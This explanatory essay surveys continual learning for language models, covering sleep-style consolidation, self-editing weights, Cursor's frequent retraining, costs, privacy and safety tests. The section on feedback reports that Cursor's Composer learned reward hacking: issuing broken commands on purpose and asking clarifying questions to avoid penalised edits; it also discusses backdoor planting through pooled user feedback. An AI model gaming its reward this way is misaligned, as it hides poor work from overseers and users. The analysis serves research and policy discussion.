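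The training in step 3 is a form of distillation, with the old model as the teacher and the updated one as the student. No outside data comes in during sleep, so the two models generate the practice text themselves. Behrouz and colleagues found that matching the teacher's probabilities gave the student the knowledge but left it poor at using it. They therefore also had the student continue a passage written by the teacher, and rewarded it for coming close to the teacher's own continuation. One part of the reward is 1 if a judging model finds that the two continuations mean the same, and 0 if not. The other part measures how similar the wording is. If both continuations are 20 tokens long and differ by 5 edits, this part is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75, provided the difference is within a set limit. If the meanings also match and the two parts have equal weight, the total reward is 0.875.

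Like the theory, this procedure has a fast store, a slow store and a transfer between them while the learner is offline. But it protects old knowledge by writing each transfer into fresh weights, whereas the 1995 theory relies on interleaving. Fresh weights eventually run out. In practice, the researchers include them in the model from the start and keep them switched off until a sleep activates them. The slowest block has no slower block to transfer its contents to, so it would fill up if the model kept learning for long enough.

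A second phase, which Behrouz and colleagues call dreaming, is for rehearsing the new knowledge and connecting it with the old. It builds on SEAL, a 2025 method from Adam Zweiger and colleagues in which a model reads a passage and writes its own training material about it. A copy of the model trains on the material and takes a test, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for material that raises the copy's score.

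The sleep version keeps this loop but has the model write more candidates, or dreams, and discards most of them, keeping those that would change the weights most and a few random ones for variety. While the model writes, each block also uses a randomly chosen group of weights normally unrelated to the subject, so that the dreams combine unrelated knowledge.

### Results for the whole design and for its parts

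Only two of the experiments use both consolidation and dreaming. In one of them, the models study passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and then answer questions about them without seeing the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after studying one passage and after studying 200 passages in a single training run.

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
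| No study | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

The full design gained 17 points after one passage, but only about 4 without dreaming. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on self-written material, which SEAL already did. Together, the additions raised the score 2 to 3 points above SEAL's. The model also studied all 200 passages at once, so the test didn't involve learning in sequence. It shows that a model can move new facts into its weights, but not that it keeps its older abilities when it does.

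The other full test used ARC puzzles and Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Sleep succeeded in 80% of attempts and SEAL in 72.5%, while the model given only the examples in its context never succeeded. Each method had five attempts at each of eight puzzles, so Sleep's lead over SEAL was three attempts out of 40. The researchers also excluded puzzles that the model couldn't solve under standard settings.

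The tests of continual learning itself use consolidation without dreaming. In one group, models with 3 and 8 billion weights learned to sort short texts into a growing number of categories, such as 77 kinds of question that customers ask a bank. Hope with sleep did best on all three datasets, ahead of elastic weight consolidation and Hope without distillation. In another test, the models learned to translate from Kalamang and Manchu, two languages absent from their pretraining. When they studied both in sequence, the model that relied only on its context returned almost to its starting performance. Hope with three consolidation stages nearly matched its results on each language alone. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model forgot at least one of the languages. These results bear most directly on premise 3, but the paper presents them as charts, and two languages make a very short sequence.

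Behrouz and colleagues tested consolidation on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Their sleep method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8% to 79.2%, compared with 75.5% for fine-tuning and 76.6% for self-distillation in a model of fixed size. Without the newly opened weights, the sleep method still scored 78.2%, so the extra capacity accounts for about one point. Extra capacity should matter most when a model learns many subjects, so this experiment, with only one, couldn't show much benefit from it.

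The extra work also takes time, so fine-tuning is four times as efficient for the same number of training steps. But fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long as the other method to reach the same mathematics scores.

### Context into fast weights

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler kind of sleep to handle long contexts. Its model combines attention with state-space blocks, which summarise earlier input in a fixed-size state. The model periodically stops and goes over its recent context several times, using a learned rule to write the content into fast weights inside the state-space blocks. It then clears its key-value cache.

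The repeated passes take computation, but they happen while the model is offline, so they don't slow its answers. Lee and colleagues tested the method on mathematical reasoning and on artificial tasks, such as following several links through a network of facts. More passes gave better results, especially on problems that needed deeper reasoning, which is evidence that offline processing can do more than save space. In terms of the brain theory, though, the model rewrites its short-term memory in a compact form without changing its slow weights.

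### Models that edit their own weights

All these methods change the weights through a learning rule. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead let a model choose the new values by reasoning. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, its graded answers to mathematics practice problems and a programming environment where it could read and change its own weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times in a session to see whether an edit helped, and the software blocked gradient calculations.

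In one session, the model found that most of its answers hit the length limit, while 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and tried edits in the late layers, but dropped them when they lowered performance. It then slightly reduced the difference between the two kinds of activity in an early layer, which raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later session, a uniform change to one setting in every linear-attention layer worked much better, raising accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems the model had never seen.

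The gain came with fewer answers running into the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without ever answering. The edit seems to have taught the model to stop more often, which is useful but different from learning more mathematics. The model also withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that included an extra check on reserved problems. Each session started from the original weights and each new edit replaced the one before, so the series shows a search for a better edit rather than lessons building on each other. Fan and colleagues also tried smaller models. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion made edits that left them unable to solve any problems.

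A parallel experiment gives reason for caution about what the model understands. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a model with only 0.8 billion weights propose edits to itself, while a fixed program kept those that raised its score on practice questions. The best version scored 62.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, up from 11.8%. Yet the model's explanations were often nonsense. One was only a statement that a chair costs $11, copied from an answer to a practice question. When the editable parts were listed in layer order, 62% of the edits went to the first layer, apparently because it was at the top of the list.

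Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. On the school problems, random edits did as well as the model in a comparable setup, with a best score of 32.8% against 31.9%. On harder problems, random search found no improvement within the same budget, while the model reached 17.3%, so its choices were sometimes better than chance. Much of the success still came from the program that tested the edits and kept the good ones.

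This also helps to explain why Ling's tiny model improved while Fan's smaller models, which were still larger than Ling's, broke themselves. Fan's smaller models had to judge which edits were worth keeping, and they judged badly. The 27-billion-weight model acted on its test results, and it is too different from Ling's for the random-search result to carry over directly. But comparing it with random search would show how much its reasoning contributes. If self-editing worked for experience in general, it would count against premise 3, because it uses neither a separate fast network nor replay.

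### What the critics say

Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago and the author of a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning "was already around" and that the method probably only makes a model "forget a little bit less". The ingredients are indeed old. *Titans* traces networks with quickly changing weights back to 1992, and the case for combining fast and slow learning is almost as old. But their age doesn't affect whether the combination works. Forgetting a little less might be enough if the improvement held up over a long series of lessons, but the experiments so far are too short to show whether it does.

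Liu's other objection is harder to answer. People still prepare tidy datasets for these systems and have to work out which parts should update and when. He said a human-level learner would have to gather its own training data from its experience, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and learn new lessons without losing old ones. The sleep framework meets a small part of this requirement, because the model writes its own practice material. But the researchers choose the passages, and the reward for a good dream depends on an existing test. A bookkeeping model learning from a confusing week would have no such test to show which of its dreams had helped.

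He also warned that a model with several learning systems running at once becomes hard to control, because nobody knows which one made a mistake. The sleep framework may reduce this problem slightly. It puts each transfer into its own group of weights, so a developer could in principle switch off a bad one, though that gets harder once later learning depends on it.

Size is another problem. The roboticist Chris Paxton noted that Hope has between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, against an estimated trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and said it seemed far from useful beyond toy tasks. Later experiments used 8 billion weights, which is still much smaller. The method's advantage may not grow with scale. Larger pretrained models forget less under some conditions, so memory blocks might help them less, or the blocks might help more because a large model has more knowledge to lose. Shibhansh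 Dohare, who led the study of loss of plasticity in *Nature*, pointed out that many academics are thinking of robots as well as language models, and a robot can meet far more kinds of situation than a text model does.

Independent checks are scarce. Di Nepi and colleagues rebuilt Titans on a small scale and found that its memory was useful but did not produce real learning on its own. The results for Hope and for the sleep framework come from the researchers who designed them. When an investor asked how far Nested Learning had brought the field towards continual learning, Behrouz called the question really hard and said that his results might be enough, "but I doubt that".

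### What success would mean for the argument

If a later version of Hope worked at a company for a year, learned a field that didn't exist when its training began, and kept its old skills throughout, Premise 4 would be false of that model, because it would have a fast store, a slow store and a way to move knowledge between them. The memory theorists would have good evidence that their design works in machines. The result would also show that neural networks of this kind can learn continually, since the new parts are themselves neural networks. Critics of language models could reply that this was no longer the kind of model they had in mind, but that reply would make the barrier a missing component that engineers can add, instead of a limit on the whole approach.

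Even this success wouldn't prove the "only" in premise 3. Researchers would also have to show that a network of the same size, without separate fast and slow parts, fails over the same year. The existing tests don't make that comparison. The tests on the two languages compared Hope with plain context, ordinary fine-tuning and a method that compresses long texts. Self-distillation in a model of fixed size did well when Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model three skills in a row, but only the mathematics test included it, and sleep beat it there by 1 to 3 points.

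If fixed-size self-distillation matched sleep over a long series of lessons, the theorists would be right that a learner must protect old knowledge but wrong that it needs two systems. If sleep clearly did better, those who think notes are enough could still be right about many jobs, unless the better learner also did those jobs better.

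## Why deployed models still do not learn from use

Some research systems change their own weights, but the assistants most people use do not. In February 2026 Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that Anthropic deploys its agents with fixed weights and that they don't learn continuously. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the other large developers work the same way. They collect feedback, train a new version, test it and release it, and no user talks to a model while it is learning. Outsiders know little about how often developers update their models. In October 2026 an opinion article in Mint still described released weights as static.

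### Products whose weights do change

The clearest exception is Tab, a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. (Cursor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor trains Tab on which suggestions users accept and reject. He contrasts this with most other providers, which release a new named model every few months.

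In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion counts as 0.75, a rejected one as −0.25 and no suggestion as 0. Showing a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gives an average reward of 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. At 20% the average is −0.05, so training teaches the model to show nothing in that case. The method needs feedback on the current version of the model, so Cursor released an updated version and collected new data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

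Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its model for larger programming jobs. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that they could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle they collect billions of tokens of user interactions, turn users' reactions into rewards, adjust all the weights, and test the result before release. In a comparison on live users, 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The gains are small, and Cursor measured them itself.

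Composer's weights therefore do learn from use, though not in the way Patel wants. Each conversation runs on a fixed version, and the next version learns from all users' reactions together. A single programmer's correction contributes a tiny part of the next update, which is unlikely to preserve it.

Several start-ups instead train weights for individual customers. Engram (2026) announced $98 million in funding in June and named Microsoft, Notion and Harvey, a legal software company, as early partners. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founders Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin explain that Engram trains adapters on a team's documents and its conversations with AI agents. This requires access to the model's weights, so it is easiest with open models. Engram claims that its models match or beat frontier models with up to 100 times fewer tokens, but the announcement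 doesn't describe the tests behind this claim. Engram also uses notes in its research with Harvey, which combines trained weights with structured notes and document search, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*.

Inc. Russia reports that another start-up, Trajectory, retrains open models on feedback from customers' work applications, and that its customers include Harvey and Nvidia. Snowflake's *Cortex Training*, in public preview, offers companies a similar service using their own logs. So by late 2026 a company could pay to have a model trained on its experience, but the most widely used assistants didn't do this for their users.

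### What separate weights cost

Serving a separate model to each user is expensive because the chips have to read each model's weights from memory to generate that user's next token. When thousands of users share a model, one reading produces a token for each of them. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3, which uses only part of its weights for each token, runs efficiently only when it is generating more than 2,400 sequences at once.

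The memory needed for the hypothetical model with 140 gigabytes of weights depends heavily on the method. Suppose 2,400 people use the model at the same time, each with a conversation of 10,000 tokens. Each conversation takes 3.3 gigabytes of KV cache, while an adapter with 0.5% as many weights as the model takes 0.7 gigabytes.

| Arrangement | Total memory for weights and caches | Memory read for each new token |
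|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 8 terabytes | 3.3 gigabytes |
| One shared model and an adapter per user | 9.7 terabytes | 4.0 gigabytes |
| A full copy of the model per user | 344 terabytes | 143 gigabytes |

Full copies need 43 times as much memory traffic as the shared model. With conversations of 1,000 tokens, the factor would be about 360, because each user's cache would be smaller. Patel's own estimate is a penalty of more than 100 times for a user who shares a set of weights with nobody else. Adapters add only about 20% to the shared model's traffic. The table leaves out training the adapters and moving them in and out of memory, but based on its figures, the overhead of personal adapters seems manageable.

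Training can even save money later. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and Arora, 2025) describes training a small KV cache on a set of documents in advance, so that the model can reuse it for many requests without rereading the text. The paper reports 26 times the throughput at the same quality, with the model's weights unchanged. Eyuboglu is now Engram's chief technology officer.

So cost is a good explanation for why nobody gets a private copy of a frontier model, but a weak one for the absence of adapters. It doesn't explain why a developer wouldn't update the one model everybody shares. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicted that weight learning would first appear in updates shared by many users and in models for large companies, and Cursor and Engram fit that prediction.

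### Forgetting over many updates

Composer could go through about 1,750 versions a year at one update every five hours. Cursor has shown that frequent updates are workable for a coding model, but its conditions are favourable, because each update draws on a large and varied group of users and the company can discard any update that lowers the model's test scores.

It is less clear how long such a chain can get. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, and has been training a much larger successor from scratch. Training from scratch removes any damage accumulated over earlier updates, but it also loses what the old weights had learned, unless the developer trains the new model on the same data or on the old model's outputs.

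A single user's conversations are a much narrower stream of data. Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, reports that writing a user's facts into a personal adapter contaminates unrelated text, and notes that most products keep such facts in a file or an index. Biderman says that capital cities rarely change, but that many other facts change all the time and are hard to imprint in weights. A program can correct a line in a file at once. Interference is therefore a strong reason to keep personal facts out of the weights, but a weaker reason to keep out skills that a whole group of users shares.

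### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Users' reactions are an imperfect measure of good work, and a model trained on them can learn to earn reward without doing good work, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its model Composer had issued an invalid command to a software tool. Composer learned to issue broken commands on purpose when a task was likely to go badly, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues caught this by monitoring how often it edited code, and changed the reward.

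Engineers found both problems because programming leaves measurable traces, but a bookkeeping model that learned to postpone awkward entries might please its users for months. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with employees who may become less honest about their hours if their firm rewards billable time. How far a model drifts this way depends on how tightly its developer limits its updates.

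Some users would also mislead the model deliberately. Patel asks how a developer that pools lessons from many users would stop someone from planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Pooling dilutes most bad feedback because honest users outnumber malicious ones. It may do little against a backdoor, though, because honest users never type the trigger phrase, so their feedback doesn't correct the response to it. Separate weights for each customer would confine the damage to that customer's model.

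Bad feedback is a serious reason not to let a public assistant learn from everyone who talks to it. It matters less inside a company, where the users are known and share an interest in the result.

### Private data

A shared model that trained on a bookkeeper's sessions might reveal one client's affairs to another. Learned information is also harder to delete. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a developer can delete a harmful document from a retrieval system but cannot reliably remove what a model has learned from it. The same problem arises when a customer asks a company to delete their data.

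Adapters help with both problems. A firm's adapter serves only that firm, and if a client's records must be deleted, the provider can discard the adapter and train another on the remaining files. This requires a new training run, though the provider could process a month's deletions in one run. Lin adds that separate models suit customers better anyway, since much of what they want to teach a model is private or conflicts with how another company does the same task.

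Protecting privacy therefore makes models more expensive to serve, because serving is cheapest when everybody's data end up in the same weights. Engram's team-sized adapters are a compromise between privacy and cost. Patel expects AI companies to push for pooling anyway, by giving discounts to customers who allow training on their sessions or by withholding the best models from those who refuse.

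### Safety tests that expire

Machine learning students are taught never to train a model on its test data. At Davos in January 2026, on a panel listed in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yejin Choi called mixing training and test data "almost a sin". A safety test applies to one set of weights, and each later update changes them. If models keep learning after release, Choi warned, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", as Transformer quotes her.

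The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives an example of how a model could change without anyone attacking it. A coding assistant refuses to help with a security exploit, and the user objects that he tests systems for a living. If 95 out of 100 people who say this are telling the truth, training on user satisfaction would push the model towards helping all 100, including the five who are lying. The habit of refusing is also stored in the same weights as everything else, so ordinary forgetting could weaken it.

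A developer could test every version, as Cursor does. But Jackson and colleagues name only tests for regressions, including the company's own coding benchmark, and outside experts who probe a model for help with biological weapons can't finish within a five-hour cycle. These experts could inspect a model every month or quarter, as Patel proposes, with limits on how much it may change between inspections. In their paper on a model that edited its own weights, Fan and colleagues also call for a person to approve each new version, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

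Amodei told Douthat that fixed weights have made safety easier, because although an agent meets millions of situations, "the alignment is a constant thing". He doubted that continual learning is necessary and wondered whether developers might keep AI safe by doing without it. He was cautious about this idea, but thought that a treaty against one particular path at least didn't seem hopeless from the start. Giving up continual learning would sacrifice little only if notes and long contexts are enough. Anthropic was also researching continual learning at the time, so his remark doesn't describe company policy.

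In the Mint article, a partner at the law firm Trilegal goes further and supposes that safety concerns are probably all that keeps AI companies from releasing such models, but he offers no evidence from the companies. Slides for the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2026) make the more modest point that methods built for static models "could be an impediment to deployment". The need for testing is a good reason not to change a powerful general model every hour, but it doesn't rule out monthly updates.

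### How much the absence proves

The main assistants don't update their weights from use, but this is evidence of a technical barrier only to the extent that cost, safety and satisfactory workarounds don't explain it. Suppose someone starts with even odds that there is a barrier, and assumes that a barrier would certainly keep assistants that learn this way off the market. If the other reasons had an 80% chance of keeping them off even without a barrier, their absence should raise the estimate from 50% to only 56%. If that chance were 20%, the estimate should rise to 83%.

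For a personal copy of a frontier model, the first case is closer to the truth, since cost alone would prevent it. A public assistant that learns from everyone at once is also a poor test, because poisoning, privacy and safety are all reasons not to build one. A better test is a company's own model that improves at the company's work each month. Adapters make it affordable, the users are mostly trustworthy, and the data can stay separate. The model's provider would also benefit greatly. Patel argues that a customer whose model had months of experience would hesitate to switch to a rival. Today a programmer can easily start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's.

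Products of this kind were only beginning to appear in 2026, and Lin, who sells one, says the field still needs research breakthroughs. She says that much of what happens at work is ambiguous and that it is hard to say what makes a result good, whereas ordinary training relies on clear examples and scores. This isn't mainly a problem of catastrophic forgetting, and a second memory system wouldn't supply the missing scores.

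*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning methods on five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept arriving while the old ones stayed in operation, and the machines produced too much data to keep and retrain on. Continual learning cut indicators of maintenance cost by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included plain fine-tuning. A machine breakdown is a much clearer signal than a client's mood, and the data doesn't come from users who might try to poison it. The result suggests that continual learning can already be worth using where the signal is clear, though in far narrower systems than a language model.

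### Retraining as a kind of consolidation

A developer that retrains its model on old and new data does part of what McClelland and colleagues think the hippocampus does for the neocortex. The developer keeps a record of recent experience, selects the useful parts and mixes them with older material while the model is offline.

But retraining a model and releasing the new version may take months, whereas a rat replays a day's events in its sleep. Patel mentions that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally for four months before releasing it to the public in June 2026. During such a gap, the model learns nothing from its future customers.

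Retraining also doesn't adapt the model to each individual's experience. Suppose half of a developer's customers record postage under office costs and the other half under delivery. A shared model trained on all their accounts learns that both are equally likely, which is true of the group but useless to each customer. In the equations of the 1995 theory, the consolidation rate *C* is above zero for knowledge that many customers share, but close to zero for one firm's habits.

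Cursor has removed most of the delay between use and training, but it pools feedback from all its users. Engram trains on one team's experience, though its founders don't say how often they update a customer's model. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which could combine fast updates with training on one organisation's experience. They report that the training signal is noisy and needs large batches of feedback. This may make the approach hard, because a single firm produces far less feedback than all of Cursor's users together.

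## How far the missing ability has held AI back

A company that can't train a model on its own experience is limited to the abilities the model had on release. According to premise 2, such a model can't be generally intelligent, however much it knew at the start. Dwarkesh Patel makes the best recent case for the premise, basing his argument on what employers pay people for rather than on brains.

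### What experience is worth at work

Patel set out the argument in a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks people are useful more because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise than because they are clever. His video editors became very good by noticing many small things about him and his audience, without anyone designing a training programme for each part of their job. A language model may start ahead of the average person, but it doesn't improve with practice. Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He was disagreeing with Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who had told him that companies could automate such jobs within five years even without further progress, because collecting training data for each task is easy enough.

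Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, explained why he thinks collecting data for each task won't work. A biologist told him at a dinner that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that it would be easy to train a network to do this. Patel answers that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task, when a new colleague could learn both from a few words of explanation.

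He also argued that AI companies' spending shows they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. The companies pay for practice environments in which models rehearse using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, which he said would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such skills on the job. But he conceded that teaching a common tool once is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately. A company could therefore buy these environments even if it expected models to learn on the job soon, so the spending is weak evidence. His point about skills that only one firm needs is harder to answer.

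### Sutskever and Karpathy

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel that he was right to stress continual learning. Sutskever thinks the term "general AI" caught on as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as chess programs that could do nothing else, and that it goes too far. He argues that humans aren't general intelligences by that standard either, because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning. He would aim for a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can become a programmer or a doctor, and he expects it to learn by trial and error after release.

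His evidence is how quickly people learn. A teenager can drive after about ten hours of practice, without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel, because she already has a reliable sense of how well she is doing. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so quickly, he said, but not why they learn mathematics and programming quickly, because those are too recent. So he suspects people have a better way of learning. He has ideas about what it is but wouldn't discuss them, for commercial reasons.

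Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, discussed the missing ability in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). He compared the transformer, the standard design of language models, to cortical tissue, and step-by-step reasoning to the work of the prefrontal cortex, then asked, "where's the hippocampus?" He thinks people build up something like a context window during the day and distil it into their brains during sleep, and that language models have no equivalent process. He suggested that a remedy might involve a small set of personal weights for each user, but said he didn't know whether engineers should be trying to copy the brain at all.

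Karpathy guessed that fixing this and the other weaknesses of AI agents, including poor computer use, would take about ten years, a figure he called an intuition from some fifteen years in the field. He had just written nanochat, a small program for building a ChatGPT-like model, and had found coding agents of little use for it. They kept trying to add a standard component for coordinating eight chips, although he had written his own. In a 2026 interview, *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI*, he said that something "flipped" in December, when he began delegating much of his programming to agents. Ordinary code is easier for them than nanochat was, but agents still became far more useful to him within about two months, even though their weights were not updated with anything they learned from him.

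### The predictions so far

In reply to Patel's June essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He expects AI to automate much of AI research first and then quickly find the missing method. Ryan Greenblatt, who also replied, mostly shared Patel's dates but thought the obstacle was one of degree. He wrote that current models are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well and learn less from each attempt, but that they were improving at both. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic was much more optimistic. Transformer quotes his prediction that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way".

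| Who | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that by 2028 AI can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, as well as a competent manager could in a week | Too early to score |
| Patel, June 2025 | Impressive demonstrations of computer use in 2026 and 2027, but no model that handles a week-long project of this kind alone | Open until the end of 2027 |
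| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that by 2032 AI learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person | Too early to score |
| Patel, December 2025 | In 2026 AI companies release something they call continual learning, which counts as progress | Right in substance, less so about the name |
| Patel, December 2025 | Continual learning at a human level takes another 5 to 10 years | Open until 2030 at the earliest |
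| Patel, December 2025 | By 2030 AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work | Revenue is growing towards this, the rest is open |
| Douglas | Continual learning "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Not met, on the ordinary meaning of the words |
| Kokotajlo | Even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028 | Too early to score |
| Karpathy | About a decade to fix the weaknesses of agents | Too early to score |

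Patel was right that partial versions would come first. Anthropic and OpenAI released their dreaming features, and in October Meta released models with Active Memory, which keeps relevant information across conversations, according to The Tribune's *Meta unveils Muse Wonder AI models to advance ‘personal superintelligence’ push* (2026). These companies mostly described these features as memory, while the start-up Trajectory uses the term "continual learning" for its service, according to Inc. Russia. Cursor's frequently retrained coding model is close to the intermediate stage in *AI 2027*, where developers add a fine-tuning run every week and then every day. The scenario placed that stage in early 2027, though for a company's main model and not for a programming tool.

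Douglas didn't say what would count as satisfying, so he could point to these features. But the main assistants still have fixed weights, and people who deploy AI in companies still complain about it. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2 December 2026) notes that the models companies use must be guided again and again, as though they were new employees. The article covers a start-up that sells a remedy, and so has a commercial interest in the complaint. Devotion's smaller model learns how an organisation works and rewrites each request before a large frozen model receives it. The start-up's chief scientist, Mark Girolami, blames the problem mainly on how companies design and deploy AI systems, and doesn't think it is necessarily a limit of the architecture.

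### What models have done with fixed weights

Models have kept improving between releases despite lacking this ability. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

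A model with a 16-hour horizon has even odds of completing a 16-hour task, and is dependable only on much shorter ones. If the odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, 90% of tasks lasting an hour and 47 minutes, and 99% of tasks lasting about ten minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The greatest limit for premise 2 is that a horizon measures success on separate tasks, so it can't show whether a model's hundredth task for the same employer goes better than its first.

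In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

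Developers also report that models do a growing share of their research. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated, using ratings made by its own models, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

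Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR investigators worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to check its progress, with access to staff and to results from unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. Staff said they used the models mainly as assistants.

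The investigators saw nothing in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but they had little confidence in this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz takes the findings as a sign that in less than a year AI may be improving itself with little human help. He also notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered the lack of continual learning one of them.

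The finding is relevant to Patel's December essay, in which he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build a system that has it. Models that speed up human researchers don't disprove this, because people still choose the direction of the research. But these models can speed up the search for a better learning method well before any model can do that search alone.

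The results in mathematics are more striking. The research group Epoch AI tests models on a set of problems called FrontierMath, the hardest part of which is Tier 4. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI had solved before. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs that a computer can check line by line, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

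This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model with fixed weights soon reaches a limit. Karpathy's agents, METR's time horizons and the mathematics all improved because developers trained new models, while each model's weights stayed fixed in use. But mathematics and software suit this kind of progress especially well, because a program can check the answers and developers can reward a model over millions of attempts, conditions that few employers can provide.

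### Where people still step in

AI agents seem to do worse when the work is less tidy. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks of 4 to 8 hours at OpenAI. These tasks are much shorter than the longest horizons on METR's chart.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), makes a broader case from data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He calculates that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that models at OpenAI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He blames the gap on testers choosing tasks with a clear pass or fail, which most work lacks. Four months is a short period, and Naam has little data from Anthropic.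 His comparison suggests that forecasts based on tests overestimated progress on real work, but it is weaker evidence that this progress has reached a limit.

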